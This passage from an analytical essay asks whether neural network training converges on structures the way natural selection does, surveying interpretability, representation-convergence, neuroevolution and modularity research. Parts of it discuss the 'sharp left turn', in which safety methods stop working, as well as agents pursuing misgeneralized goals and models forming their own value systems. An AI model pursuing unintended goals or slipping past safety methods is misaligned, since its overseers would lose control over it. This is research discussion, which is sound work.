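The coin experiment doesn't prove that the agents represented the end of the course as a goal, since they may only have learned to keep running right. The same uncertainty applies to turtle hatchlings that crawl towards street lamps. Examining a system's internal mechanisms may not resolve it either. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that different systems can pursue the same goal through very different mechanisms, and that a goal may depend partly on the environment.

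Ulisse Mini and colleagues came closer to a direct test in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). They studied a network that had learned to guide a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese, and found 11 channels that tracked the cheese's location. By changing the activity in these channels, they could partly control where the mouse went without retraining the network. So the network had a representation of its target that they could change separately, at least to some extent. But they changed only where the network represented the target as being. A test comparable to outcome devaluation in rats would have to make the cheese worthless to the network while leaving its knowledge of the maze intact.

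## What independently trained models share

Separate training runs are the nearest thing in machine learning to separate lineages. Researchers can train two networks from different random parameters until they perform equally well, then compare their internals. Researchers have disagreed about whether such networks arrive at the same solution, even for a task as simple as adding hours on a clock.

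### The clock and the pizza

On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1, because three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. This is called modular addition. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (*The Clock and the Pizza*, 2023) trained small transformers to do it on a clock with 59 hours. The networks usually represented the numbers as points on a circle, although the training data contained only sums.

Some networks then added the two angles, a method called the clock algorithm that Neel Nanda and colleagues had found earlier. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90 degrees. They add up to 390 degrees, which is the same as 30 degrees, the position of 1.

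Other networks used a different method, the pizza algorithm, which finds the point halfway between the two numbers on a circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 10 and 3 lies on the line through the centre that joins half past twelve to half past six. The midpoints of 11 and 2 and of 4 and 9 lie on the same line, because these pairs also add up to 1 on the clock. Each answer has its own line, so the network can work out the answer from the slice of the circle that contains the midpoint.

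The pizza algorithm fails when the two numbers are opposite each other, because their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which lies on every line. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 1 + 7 = 8 and 2 + 8 = 10, but both pairs have the same midpoint. A 59-hour clock has no exact opposites, but pairs that are nearly opposite still cause errors. The networks make up for this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a pizza network to one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4%. A clock network with three circles got every sum right.

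The network's design largely determined which algorithm it learned. The clock algorithm adds angles, which requires multiplication. A transformer can multiply using its attention mechanism, the part that controls how much each input influences the others. The pizza algorithm doesn't need multiplication. A network with ordinary attention learned the clock algorithm, while one whose attention was fixed learned the pizza algorithm. When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention and the size of the network, the learned algorithm switched sharply between the two. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm in parallel, and others didn't use circles at all.

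### A common algorithm

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm, which it calls the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The name comes from an old result about identifying a number from its remainders. Suppose an hour on a 12-hour clock leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, and 2 when divided by 4. The first remainder narrows the hour to 1, 4, 7 or 10, and the second narrows it to 2, 6 or 10, so the hour must be 10.

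A 59-hour clock can't be divided up like this because 59 is prime, but the networks do something similar. A typical neuron's activity rises and falls in a regular wave as one of the input numbers goes round the clock. Neurons with the same frequency narrow the answer to a rough set of candidates, and the right answer is the one that fits every frequency. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in clock networks, pizza networks and plain networks without attention, with up to four layers.

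A loose enough description would fit any network, so the common algorithm is informative only if it leads to testable predictions. One is that the number of frequencies a network needs will grow very slowly with the size of the clock. By McCracken and colleagues' formula, five random frequencies on a 59-hour clock are enough to give a 90% chance that the right answer beats every other by at least a tenth of its own score. A 5,900-hour clock needs only nine for the same chance. The number of frequencies in trained networks did grow at about this logarithmic rate, except in the simplest kind of network, which has one hidden layer and no learned representation of the inputs. That kind used about one frequency for every two hours on the clock, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why adding a layer changes this.

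These networks converged on a general strategy but not on the steps that carry it out. The steps matter for predicting mistakes. Only the pizza algorithm has trouble with opposite numbers, so knowing the general strategy isn't enough to tell which sums to check.

### The platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks with different designs and objectives, including some trained only on images and some only on text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects; images and text correspond to the shadows.

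A network represents each input as a list of numbers. These numbers stand for different things in different networks, so researchers instead compare which inputs each network represents similarly. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model represented most similarly, then did the same for its caption with a language model. If two of the ten captions belong to any of the ten pictures, the score is 0.2. The average score over all the pictures measures how well the models align, and unrelated models would score about 0.01.

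Huh and colleagues found that language models that were better at predicting text aligned better with vision models, but the highest alignment score was only 0.16. They leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference. They also compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks were more alike.

Huh and colleagues suggest that independently trained models develop similar representations because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. Nayebi's theorems on capable agents support this explanation, since two agents with low regret on the same tests must both keep the distinctions that those tests depend on. Huh and colleagues add that larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and that networks tend towards simple solutions.

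Huh and colleagues also describe an idealized world in which convergence would be exact. Some training methods make a network represent two things as similar if they occur together more often than chance would predict. If a picture and a description each preserved everything about an event, pictures would occur together exactly as often as the matching descriptions, so a network trained on pictures and one trained on descriptions would learn the same similarities. They acknowledge that real descriptions leave a lot out and that some ideas, such as a belief in free speech, are hard to convey in a picture. They found that more detailed captions improved alignment between the two kinds of network.

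*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but rejects the platonic interpretation. It argues that the "statistical model of reality" is not itself a representation, so representations can't converge on it.

### Testing the platonic hypothesis

Some of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show that some common measures give higher similarity scores to networks that use more numbers to represent each input, even when the networks are unrelated. Having more layers also raises the score, because researchers usually report the best match between any two layers, and more layers give more chances of a lucky match.

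To build a null model, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, then repeated the comparison, including the search for the best layers. They counted only similarity above the level that 95% of the shuffled comparisons stayed below. Under CKA, a popular measure that takes all the similarities between inputs into account, the correlation between a language model's ability and its alignment with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, but under the nearest-neighbour measure it stayed at about 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

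*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. For each network, the researchers joined all the inputs into a single tree with the shortest possible total length, then counted the links that two networks had in common. More capable models shared more links, even after the same kind of shuffling. The trend weakened when the links also had to be of similar length.

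A more damaging problem is that using only 1,024 pictures makes the neighbour test too easy. If a collection contains only two cars, both models will probably pick the second car as the first one's neighbour. In a collection of millions, a vision model may pick a car photographed from the same angle, while a language model may pick a caption that names the same make. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that alignment between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pictures to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections.

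When Koepke and colleagues instead compared the nearest 1% of each collection, alignment between vision and language stayed stable as the collections grew. So vision and language models seem to agree on broad categories but arrange the details differently. Longer captions improved alignment only up to about 100 to 250 words. In newer language models, alignment with vision no longer rose with scores on reasoning and knowledge tests, though it still rose somewhat with scores on tests closer to text prediction.

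When independently trained models learn the same broad categories, this is weak evidence that training favours any particular internal mechanism. Pictures and captions describe the same world, so any method that learns their main regularities should separate cars from dogs. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) raises the possibility that the structure inside trained networks mainly reflects the structure of their data.

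### Equal performance with different representations

If selection for performance made networks alike, one might expect the best networks to be the most similar. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, show that this isn't always so. They trained identical networks on separate samples of noisy data. For a very simple network, they could calculate the correlation between what two copies learn:

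ρ = *S* / (*S* + 1/(*α* − 1))

*S* is the ratio of signal to noise, and *α* is the number of training examples divided by the number of input variables. The formula holds when *α* is above 1. If *S* is 5, the correlation is 0.83 with twice as many examples as variables, but only 0.33 with 10% more examples than variables. It falls to zero when there are equal numbers of each, because the network then has just enough freedom to fit all the noise in its own sample. With half as many examples as variables, the correlation partly recovers, to 0.36, according to a second formula.

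More complicated networks, including some that classified photographs, followed a similar pattern. In the experiments with artificial data, networks trained on plenty of examples performed about equally well whether the data were clean or noisy, but those trained on cleaner data were more alike. When examples were very scarce, the networks trained on cleaner data were still more alike but performed worse. So one group of networks can be more alike than another without being better at the task.

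Training history also has a lasting effect on a network. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) trained pairs of small networks to recognize handwritten digits, starting both networks in each pair with the same parameters. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, while the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on all ten digits, using the same examples in the same order. In 16 of the 20 pairs, both networks reached at least 97% accuracy, and their accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of each other.

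Those matched pairs still disagreed on about 3% of images, and their representations differed by an average of 0.139 on a CKA-based scale where 0 means a perfect match. In a longer run with five pairs, the difference rose from 0.153 after 10,000 steps of shared training to 0.190 after 50,000. This is a small example of contingency, since the order of early training affected the final structure. But the difference may not matter much for the task. When Mutlu trained new classifiers on the two networks' representations, the classifiers were almost equally accurate if they had 500 examples of each digit.

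### Comparisons with the human brain

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment between Brains and AI*, describe the resemblance between AI models and brains as convergent evolution, and compare it to the resemblance between vertebrate and cephalopod eyes. They compared 594 vision models and 36 language models with brain scans of people looking at photographs. The vision models were given the same photographs, and the language models were given captions. More capable models resembled the brain more closely, with a correlation of 0.89 for language models and 0.53 for vision models.

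Model size could explain part of these correlations, because larger models tend to be more capable and CKA, the similarity measure Shen and colleagues used, can make larger networks look more alike. *Convergent Evolution across Modalities, Scales and Training Trajectories*, a later presentation of the work, reports that the correlations fall to 0.54 and 0.31 after controlling for model size. A correlation of 0.54 accounts for only about 29% of the variation that size leaves unexplained. Some relationship seems to remain, but it is much weaker than the original figures suggest. The control may also be incomplete, because two models with the same number of parameters can have different widths and depths.

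The resemblance to the brain also tended to appear before good performance. In nine of ten tests, earlier changes in resemblance helped predict later performance during training, while the reverse held in three. Shen and colleagues suggest that brain-like representations may be a necessary step towards greater ability. But networks might first learn broad features of their data and then the details that improve test scores, in which case the resemblance needn't cause the improvement.

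The language models resembled the brain more than the vision models did, even though the people in the scanner were looking at pictures. This may be because the measure mostly reflects the general content of a scene, such as whether it shows food or a street, rather than how the brain processes an image. If so, the study is evidence of shared categories, like the comparisons between vision and language models.

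### Counting independent models

The 36 language models in Shen and colleagues' study are not all independent cases. The study includes both Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B, which is Llama-3.1-8B with further training. Counting these two as independent cases is like counting two dolphin species as separate origins of echolocation.

Biologists can correct for shared ancestry with a family tree, but one would be much harder to draw for AI models because each model inherits from many sources at once. Developers reuse published architectures and training methods, collect text from the same websites, and sometimes train one model on another's output. Huh and colleagues acknowledge a related source of bias, which is that researchers often try to make AI systems think like people and favour designs that run well on the available chips. Models might therefore become more alike even if very different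 kinds of intelligence would work equally well.

A match between two models is stronger evidence when the models have less in common. The five Sokoban networks that learned the same planning mechanism differed only in their random starting points, so their match shows that the result wasn't luck, but not that a network with another design would learn the same thing. Models trained only on images and models trained only on text are among the most independent pairs available, and in Koepke and colleagues' tests they shared little beyond broad categories. Even these pairs aren't fully independent, because people chose what to photograph and what to write about.

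*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) applies the idea to networks that predict how a scene will change. It proposes that all sufficiently capable world models of the same environment will converge. It reports evidence for this, but also finds that the network's architecture limits the convergence.

### The convergent abstraction hypothesis

In May 2026, Kulveit proposed the *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* as a more modest alternative to the platonic hypothesis. In Kulveit's view, learners form similar concepts when they have similar data and face similar pressures, but the similarity may disappear if the architecture or the pressures change. A stronger view, the natural abstraction hypothesis, holds that the world itself has summaries that many different minds will find.

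All learners are under pressure to limit how much they compute. A complete physical description of an apple would take about 10²⁵ numbers, but a few, such as its position and momentum, are often enough to predict where it will go. Kulveit therefore expects almost any learner to form the concept of a solid object. Concepts such as money and promises should be common only among learners that study people.

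Image classifiers show how fragile convergence can be. An ordinary classifier matches human judgments about which photographs show apples, but adding a pattern barely visible to people can make it label an apple as a toaster. Its concept of an apple matches the human one on ordinary photographs, but not on images designed to exploit the difference.

Stanislav Fort and a colleague trained classifiers to give consistent answers when they received the same image at several resolutions. These classifiers were much harder to fool, and the changes that did fool them made sense to people. For example, the change that made a classifier label an elephant as a dinosaur turned the elephant green and gave it spikes. Kulveit concludes that networks trained on internet images converge on human-like visual concepts, but only if something forces them to treat an object as the same at different scales.

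One reader replied that the difference from natural abstractions was unclear. If learners only need to share pressure to predict well and use few resources, then nearly all of them do, and the resulting concepts could be treated as features of the world. Learners with different senses should still agree on many of them. But ordinary image classifiers are under both pressures and still don't quite form the human concept, so at least some human concepts seem to need more than these pressures.

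Kulveit is mainly concerned about moral concepts. A model's idea of what is good might match people's in every ordinary case and still diverge when a powerful system optimizes for it, as the concept of an apple does. Another reader pointed out that human moral instincts probably evolved in primates that cooperate in large groups, so intelligent social insects might not share them. A third suggested comparing learners by training one on another's labels, then checking whether both label new cases the same way.

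### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

Language models learn by predicting text, which raises the question of whether accurate prediction leads to an accurate world model. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues tested this by training a transformer to predict planetary orbits, which it did very accurately. But when they examined how it extended a small amount of new information to other cases, its predictions implied a law of force that made no physical sense. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should have been able to work out the forces on the planets easily.

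The network may have learned a different model rather than none. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) trained similar networks and found that the model they learned depended on how much history they could use. Networks with a long history fitted an ellipse to the planet's past positions, which is how Johannes Kepler described orbits. Networks that could use only the last two positions computed gravitational forces, as Newton did. Two positions show roughly where the planet is and how fast it is moving, which is enough to predict its next move with Newton's laws but not enough to fit an ellipse.

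The Newtonian model appeared only after the researchers also changed how the network handled positions, for example by having it predict them as continuous quantities. So selection for accurate prediction favoured some model of orbits, but the network's design determined which one. The difference would matter outside the training data, for example if a second star passed by and pulled the planet off its ellipse. Only the Newtonian model could be extended to predict the planet's new path.

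### Preferences in language models

There is less evidence about goals. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes described in words, and looked for utilities that would explain the choices. Larger models gave more consistent answers, with fewer circular preferences, and a single scale of utilities fitted their choices better. The utilities of different models also became more alike as the models grew. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models develop value systems of their own as they become more capable.

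The larger models came closer to acting as if they had a single goal, by the standard of the coherence theorems. But the method usually forces a model to pick one outcome, even if it would otherwise decline to choose, so it may miss the incomplete preferences that Thornley describes. The answers can also depend on how researchers present the questions. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found in 2025 that changing the presentation made the results of surveys of language models' cultural values unstable.

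Consistent answers could also come from prediction alone. People's writing contains many fairly stable opinions about which outcomes are better, and a larger model predicts that writing more accurately. It might therefore rank outcomes consistently without steering towards any of them, just as the Othello network represented the board without trying to win. Training on shared text would also explain why different models have similar utilities, so that similarity is poor evidence that training independently produces the same goals.

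*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* objects more generally that nobody can objectively measure how goal-directed a system is. That is a good reason not to treat a fitted set of utilities as a goal found inside the model. But researchers can test whether a particular description predicts how a system will behave in new circumstances.

A devaluation test for language models would be more informative than asking them more questions about their preferences. Researchers could have a model work towards a result over many steps, let it learn from a separate document that the result has become worthless, and see whether it changes course.

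## Natural selection and gradient descent compared

The third premise of the argument from biology is that training resembles natural selection in the respects that made structures recur. Evidence from animals is relevant to AI only if this premise is true. Both processes improve a system through many small changes, but mutations are random, while gradient descent calculates which way to change each parameter. Under some conditions, this difference disappears on average.

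### When random mutation matches gradient descent

Two people are trying to get down a hill in thick fog. One feels the slope underfoot and steps straight downhill. The other takes a small step in a random direction and goes back if it led uphill. The second person wanders, but the average position of thousands of people doing this from the same starting point would move straight downhill.

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, prove that something similar holds for neural networks. In their version of evolution, each mutation adds a small random number to every parameter. The algorithm keeps any mutation that reduces the network's error. If a mutation increases the error *U* by Δ*U*, the algorithm keeps it with probability e^(−βΔ*U*), so a higher β makes selection stricter. When mutations are very small, the average change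 in the parameters *x* at each step is

Δ*x* = −(βσ²/2) ∇*U*

Here σ is the typical size of the change to one parameter, and ∇*U* is the gradient, the direction in which the error rises fastest. This is gradient descent with a step size set by βσ²/2. A single run follows the same path with random noise added. If the algorithm rejects every harmful mutation, the average over runs still moves down the gradient, but it no longer moves faster where the slope is steeper.

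Whitelam's team checked this on a network with 7,489 parameters that learned to reproduce a wave. The average of 100 evolutionary runs was almost identical to the network that gradient descent produced. The two no longer matched when the mutations were larger.

The proof covers a single network mutating on its own. Whitelam and colleagues exclude populations whose members exchange information, and mutations that change which neurons connect to which. Both exclusions apply to animals, since sex mixes the genes of two parents and mutations can duplicate or delete whole genes. A lineage is also a single run rather than an average of many, so its path can differ greatly from the gradient.

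Despite the equivalence, the two methods also differ in speed. When the algorithm rejects every harmful mutation, the formula gives average progress of about 0.4σ per step, however many parameters there are. A mutation to all 7,489 parameters has a total length of about 87σ, so only about half a percent of that length is progress, whereas a gradient descent step goes entirely downhill. With a billion parameters, the fraction for mutation would be about one in 80,000.

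### A common equation for learning and selection

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, proposes a single form for natural selection and most learning algorithms:

Δθ = **Mf** + **b** + **ξ**

The change in the parameters, Δθ, depends on a force **f**, which is usually the slope of performance with respect to each parameter. The metric **M** rescales movement in each direction. The bias **b** includes effects such as momentum, which keeps an algorithm moving in its recent direction. The term **ξ** is random noise.

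In natural selection, θ stands for the average traits of a population, and **M** describes how much those traits vary and whether they vary together. Suppose selection favours longer legs and larger brains equally strongly, but leg length has four times the variance of brain size. If the two traits vary independently, leg length will change four times as fast. If brain size doesn't vary at all, it won't change, even if selection strongly favours larger brains. In simple gradient descent, **M** scales the gradient equally for every parameter, so a lack of variation never prevents change in any direction.

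Frank derives the equation from the Price equation, which divides any change in a population's average into two parts. One part comes from some members succeeding more than others, and the other from changes in the members themselves. Frank describes the result as a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis. Two processes can fit the equation and have different outcomes, so it can't show that natural selection and gradient descent produce the same things. But it does help identify where they differ, as the example of brain size shows.

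### Genomes, brains and weights

Gradient descent directly sets the strength of each connection in an artificial neural network, while natural selection acts on genes, which specify how a brain grows and learns. The human genome can hold at most about 6 billion bits of information, too little to specify the strength of each of the something like 100 trillion connections in an adult brain.

According to Frank, selection produces better learners when systems pass on only their starting state, and better responses to a particular challenge when they pass on what they have learned. Animals mostly fit the first case, and ordinary training is closer to the second.

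Learning can also change what selection is able to find. Frank gives a simplified version of a model by Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan, in which each individual inherits a string of 20 ones and zeros. Only one string has high fitness, and a random string has about a one in a million chance of matching it. All the others are equally bad, so selection can't favour strings that are closer to the target. But if each individual can try some random changes during its life, one whose string starts close to the target is more likely to reach it and so leave more offspring. The offspring inherit only the original string, but selection can now gradually move the population towards the target.

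This difference weakens the inference from brains to networks. A small genome can't encode a separate response to every situation, so there is selection pressure for general methods of learning. A network with billions of parameters can store an enormous number of special rules, and training may produce those instead. In addition, the fruit bats learned their maps of their trees, and the rats learned about the lever, within their own lifetimes. Evolution produced their ability to learn, so the closest parallel to training in these cases may be the animals' own learning.

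### Blind and directed change

A gradient gives a direction of improvement for every parameter at once, so training should usually be better than mutation at finding structures that can be reached through small improvements. If evolution produced a structure this way, there is some reason to expect training could too, provided the network's design allows it.

But mutations can also make large changes in a single step. The bobtail squid's 193 copies of one lens gene presumably came from repeated duplication, and a mutation can add a whole body segment. Gradient descent can't copy a working part of a network or add a new layer, although a programmer can. Structures that evolved because existing parts were duplicated and then modified are therefore less likely to recur in training.

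Chance also matters more in natural selection than in gradient descent. Random changes in how common a mutation is, called genetic drift, outweigh selection if the mutation changes reproductive success by less than roughly 1/(2*N*), where *N* is the number of breeding adults. With 10,000 adults, the threshold is 0.005%. Even a new mutation with a 1% advantage disappears about 98 times out of 100, because its first few carriers may die or fail to breed by accident. The fig wasp that lays slightly too many sons loses at most a thousandth of her reproductive success, and drift would outweigh that difference in a population of fewer than about 500.

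Training is also noisy because each step normally uses only a small batch of examples. But a small, consistent benefit can build up over many batches, and one unrepresentative batch doesn't erase it. So a structure with a small benefit could appear in networks but be missing from large animals, which tend to have small populations. A structure that recurs in such animals despite drift probably had a substantial benefit.

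### Costs, rivals and training data

An animal's brain uses energy and lengthens the time the animal takes to grow up. A developer usually fixes a network's size before training, and running the network then takes about the same amount of compute whether it uses all its parameters or only some. This difference removes one reason Kulveit and Hadshar suggest for most animals being only weakly agentic, so training might produce planners where natural selection wouldn't. It also removes a reason to discard a world model that a narrow task doesn't need. But structures that arise because neurons use a lot of energy, as grid cells may, should be less common in networks.

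Animals also face rivals that evolve. Edouard Harris, replying to Wentworth, called neural network training "selection without competition" and wondered whether tight competition always leads to general reasoning, as social competition may have made some animals intelligent. Most training lacks this pressure, but networks that learn a game by playing against copies of themselves face it.

Designers can make up for some of this by choosing harder and more varied tasks than any animal faces. The theorems on capable agents suggest that an agent needs more predictive information to do well on such tasks. But designers also decide what the tasks reward, and a dataset that never requires long-range choices creates little pressure to plan, however large it is.

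Language models also differ from animals in that they learn from text written by people who have goals and make plans. Predicting this text well may require modelling those people, and imitating them may produce agent-like behaviour directly. This makes agent-like structure more likely in language models but weaker as evidence of convergence. The structure may have come from the people who wrote the text, much as the chess network Leela's look-ahead may have come from the search program it learned to imitate.

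### Pope's case against evolutionary analogies

Some AI safety researchers expect a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's abilities suddenly become much more general and the methods that kept it safe stop working. They often point to human history, in which our ancestors' abilities grew slowly for millions of years before human culture transformed the planet in a few thousand. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) argues that this leap had a cause that AI training lacks.

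Pope thinks the cause is that animals learn a great deal during their lives and lose nearly all of it when they die. If a brain updates itself twice a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates while evolution takes a single step. Culture let humans pass on some of this learning. Even if only a ten-thousandth of it survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

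AI developers don't train a system for billions of steps, delete it, and make one small adjustment to the starting point of the next. Pope argues that to recreate the human leap, they would have to build an inner learner whose objective leaves out human values, give it billions of times more optimization than the outer process, and let it run unsupervised. This would also be a poor use of computing power. One method with two such loops used 10 to 40 times more computation on the inner loop than on the outer one, and later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner loop.

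Pope applies the same reasoning to human goals. Modern people learn from modern surroundings, so Pope counts them and ancient people as separate training runs, rather than as one system that was trained in the past and then moved to modern cities. On this view, differences in their behaviour are poor evidence about what one trained network will do when its inputs change. This includes the use of contraception, a common example of a system pursuing the wrong goal outside its training environment.

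This is a good objection to the contraception example, but it is weaker against the jewel beetle example. A male beetle probably learns little before he tries to mate with a bottle, so his mistake comes mainly from an inherited response triggered by a new object. The agents that ran past the moved coin are even better evidence, because they are trained networks and the comparison doesn't depend on evolution.

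In a later comment, Pope added that optimization with access to a system's parameters gives better control than optimization without it, even if nobody understands how the system works inside. That seems right for behaviour that training can measure. But control over behaviour doesn't determine which internal structure will produce it, since a wall-follower and a planner can score equally well in a maze.

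### Replies to Pope

Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, objects that evolution must provide some evidence, because we would surely expect something different from AI if civilization had developed gradually over millions of years and people had consciously tried to spread their genes. Mowshowitz also doubts that an inner learner needs billions of times more optimization than the outer process, since being better at the relevant tasks may be enough. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-4 presumably already simulates optimizers to predict people who have goals.

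Pope answered that an observation is evidence for a hypothesis only if the hypothesis makes it more likely. Once culture could preserve learning, a leap was almost certain, whether or not optimization has a general tendency to produce leaps. So the human leap doesn't help us tell whether that tendency exists.

This reasoning is valid, but it depends on how sure we are that Pope has explained the leap. Suppose we are 80% confident that the explanation is complete, in which case the leap was certain with or without a general tendency. If the explanation is incomplete, suppose the leap was certain with the tendency but had only a 10% chance without it. The overall chance of a leap without the tendency is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 82%, compared with 100% with it. Seeing the leap should therefore raise the odds of a general tendency by a factor of about 1.2, which is weak evidence. One reason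 to doubt that the explanation is complete is that young chimpanzees also learn to use tools by watching their elders, yet chimpanzee culture never made a similar leap.

Mowshowitz also argues that the parallel could return in another form, because AI systems that help with AI research, or collect new training data for themselves, resemble people who teach the next generation. Pope agrees that these processes could make progress very fast, but thinks the jump would be smaller than the human one and easier to study in advance. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, pointed out in a comment on Pope's essay that language models at the time couldn't learn autonomously as people do, but that future ones might. Byrnes later reviewed the dispute in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), where he sets out the case from human evolution but argues that the analogy isn't great.

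Most of this dispute is about how quickly AI will improve and whether it will keep the goals its developers intended. The argument from convergence is about which structures training will produce, and Pope's test can be applied to it case by case. Camera eyes evolved repeatedly because of how light behaves, and engineers who build cameras face the same optics. Similarities that arise from the task can carry over to AI, but those that arise from genes or death probably won't.

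In response to the objection that biology is very different from AI, Kulveit and Hadshar argue that evolution searched through ways of processing information as well as through bodies. But the best-established convergences are in eyes and body shapes, where physics limits the options, while planning has only two probable origins in animals.

### Modularity as a test case

Modularity allows a more direct comparison, because researchers can select for the same task in different ways and see whether separate parts appear. Wentworth's strict standard for agent-like structure requires such parts. Organisms have them, but *Evolution of Modularity* notes that simulated evolution usually produces systems without clearly separate parts.

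Kashtan and Alon, in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005), proposed that organisms are modular because their environments change in a modular way. They evolved logic circuits and small neural networks. The neural networks had to recognize certain patterns on the left and right sides of an image four pixels wide and two high. When the goal was always to report whether both sides had a pattern, the networks evolved without clear modules. When the goal kept switching between "left and right" and "left or right", they evolved one module for each side and a small final part that combined the two answers.

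The two goals share the problem of recognizing each side, so a modular network has to change only its final part when the goal switches. In a non-modular network, a change that helps with the new goal is likely to disrupt another part of the network. Kashtan and Alon suggest that repeated switching guides the population to a region where good solutions to each goal lie close together. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues later reproduced the effect in a model simple enough to solve exactly, and used it to explain why changing goals can make evolution much faster (*An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, 2009).

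The effect has been hard to reproduce. In 2022, some alignment researchers tried to repeat the neural-network experiment with a simpler way of choosing which networks reproduced. Their networks stayed non-modular under both fixed and switching goals, even when they varied the mutation rate and population size. They suspected that switching between the same two goals may favour networks that adapt easily to that particular switch, whether or not they are modular. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* also found no increase in modularity in simulated hosts and parasites with alternating targets, under any combination of settings tested.

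Other conditions seem to matter more. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) kept the goal fixed but penalized networks for having more connections. These networks became significantly more modular than networks selected for performance alone, and adapted faster to new environments. According to *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, the experiment used a similar eight-pixel task, in which a network can deal with each side separately before combining the answers. Animals always face this pressure because connections in a brain take up space and energy.

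Whether networks evolve to be modular also depends on the type of mutation. In *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013) found that mutations that multiply each connection strength by a random number produce modular networks if the goal is itself modular, while mutations that add a random number mostly don't. Multiplying a connection strength that is close to zero leaves it close to zero, so unneeded connections tend to stay weak, whereas addition keeps restoring them.

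The proof by Whitelam and colleagues assumes that mutations add random numbers to connection strengths. So the simulated evolution that best matches gradient descent uses the kind of mutation that mostly fails to produce modules. In Frank's terms, mutations that multiply connection strengths change the metric, because strong connections then vary more than weak ones. Two selection processes can therefore reward the same performance but favour different structures.

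This doesn't show that gradient descent produces tangled networks, because the alignment researchers' failed replication used an evolutionary algorithm. They planned a gradient-descent version in which an image network would recognize two handwritten digits and then either add or subtract them. Unlike Kashtan and Alon's experiment, ordinary training often mixes examples of different tasks in the same batch, so the network doesn't have to switch from one goal to another.

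Networks trained by gradient descent apparently have some modular structure, even when nobody varies their goals to encourage it. The reason is still unclear. Nayebi's theorems don't explain it, because they don't require separate parts. Weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, may be part of the explanation, because it mildly penalizes connections.
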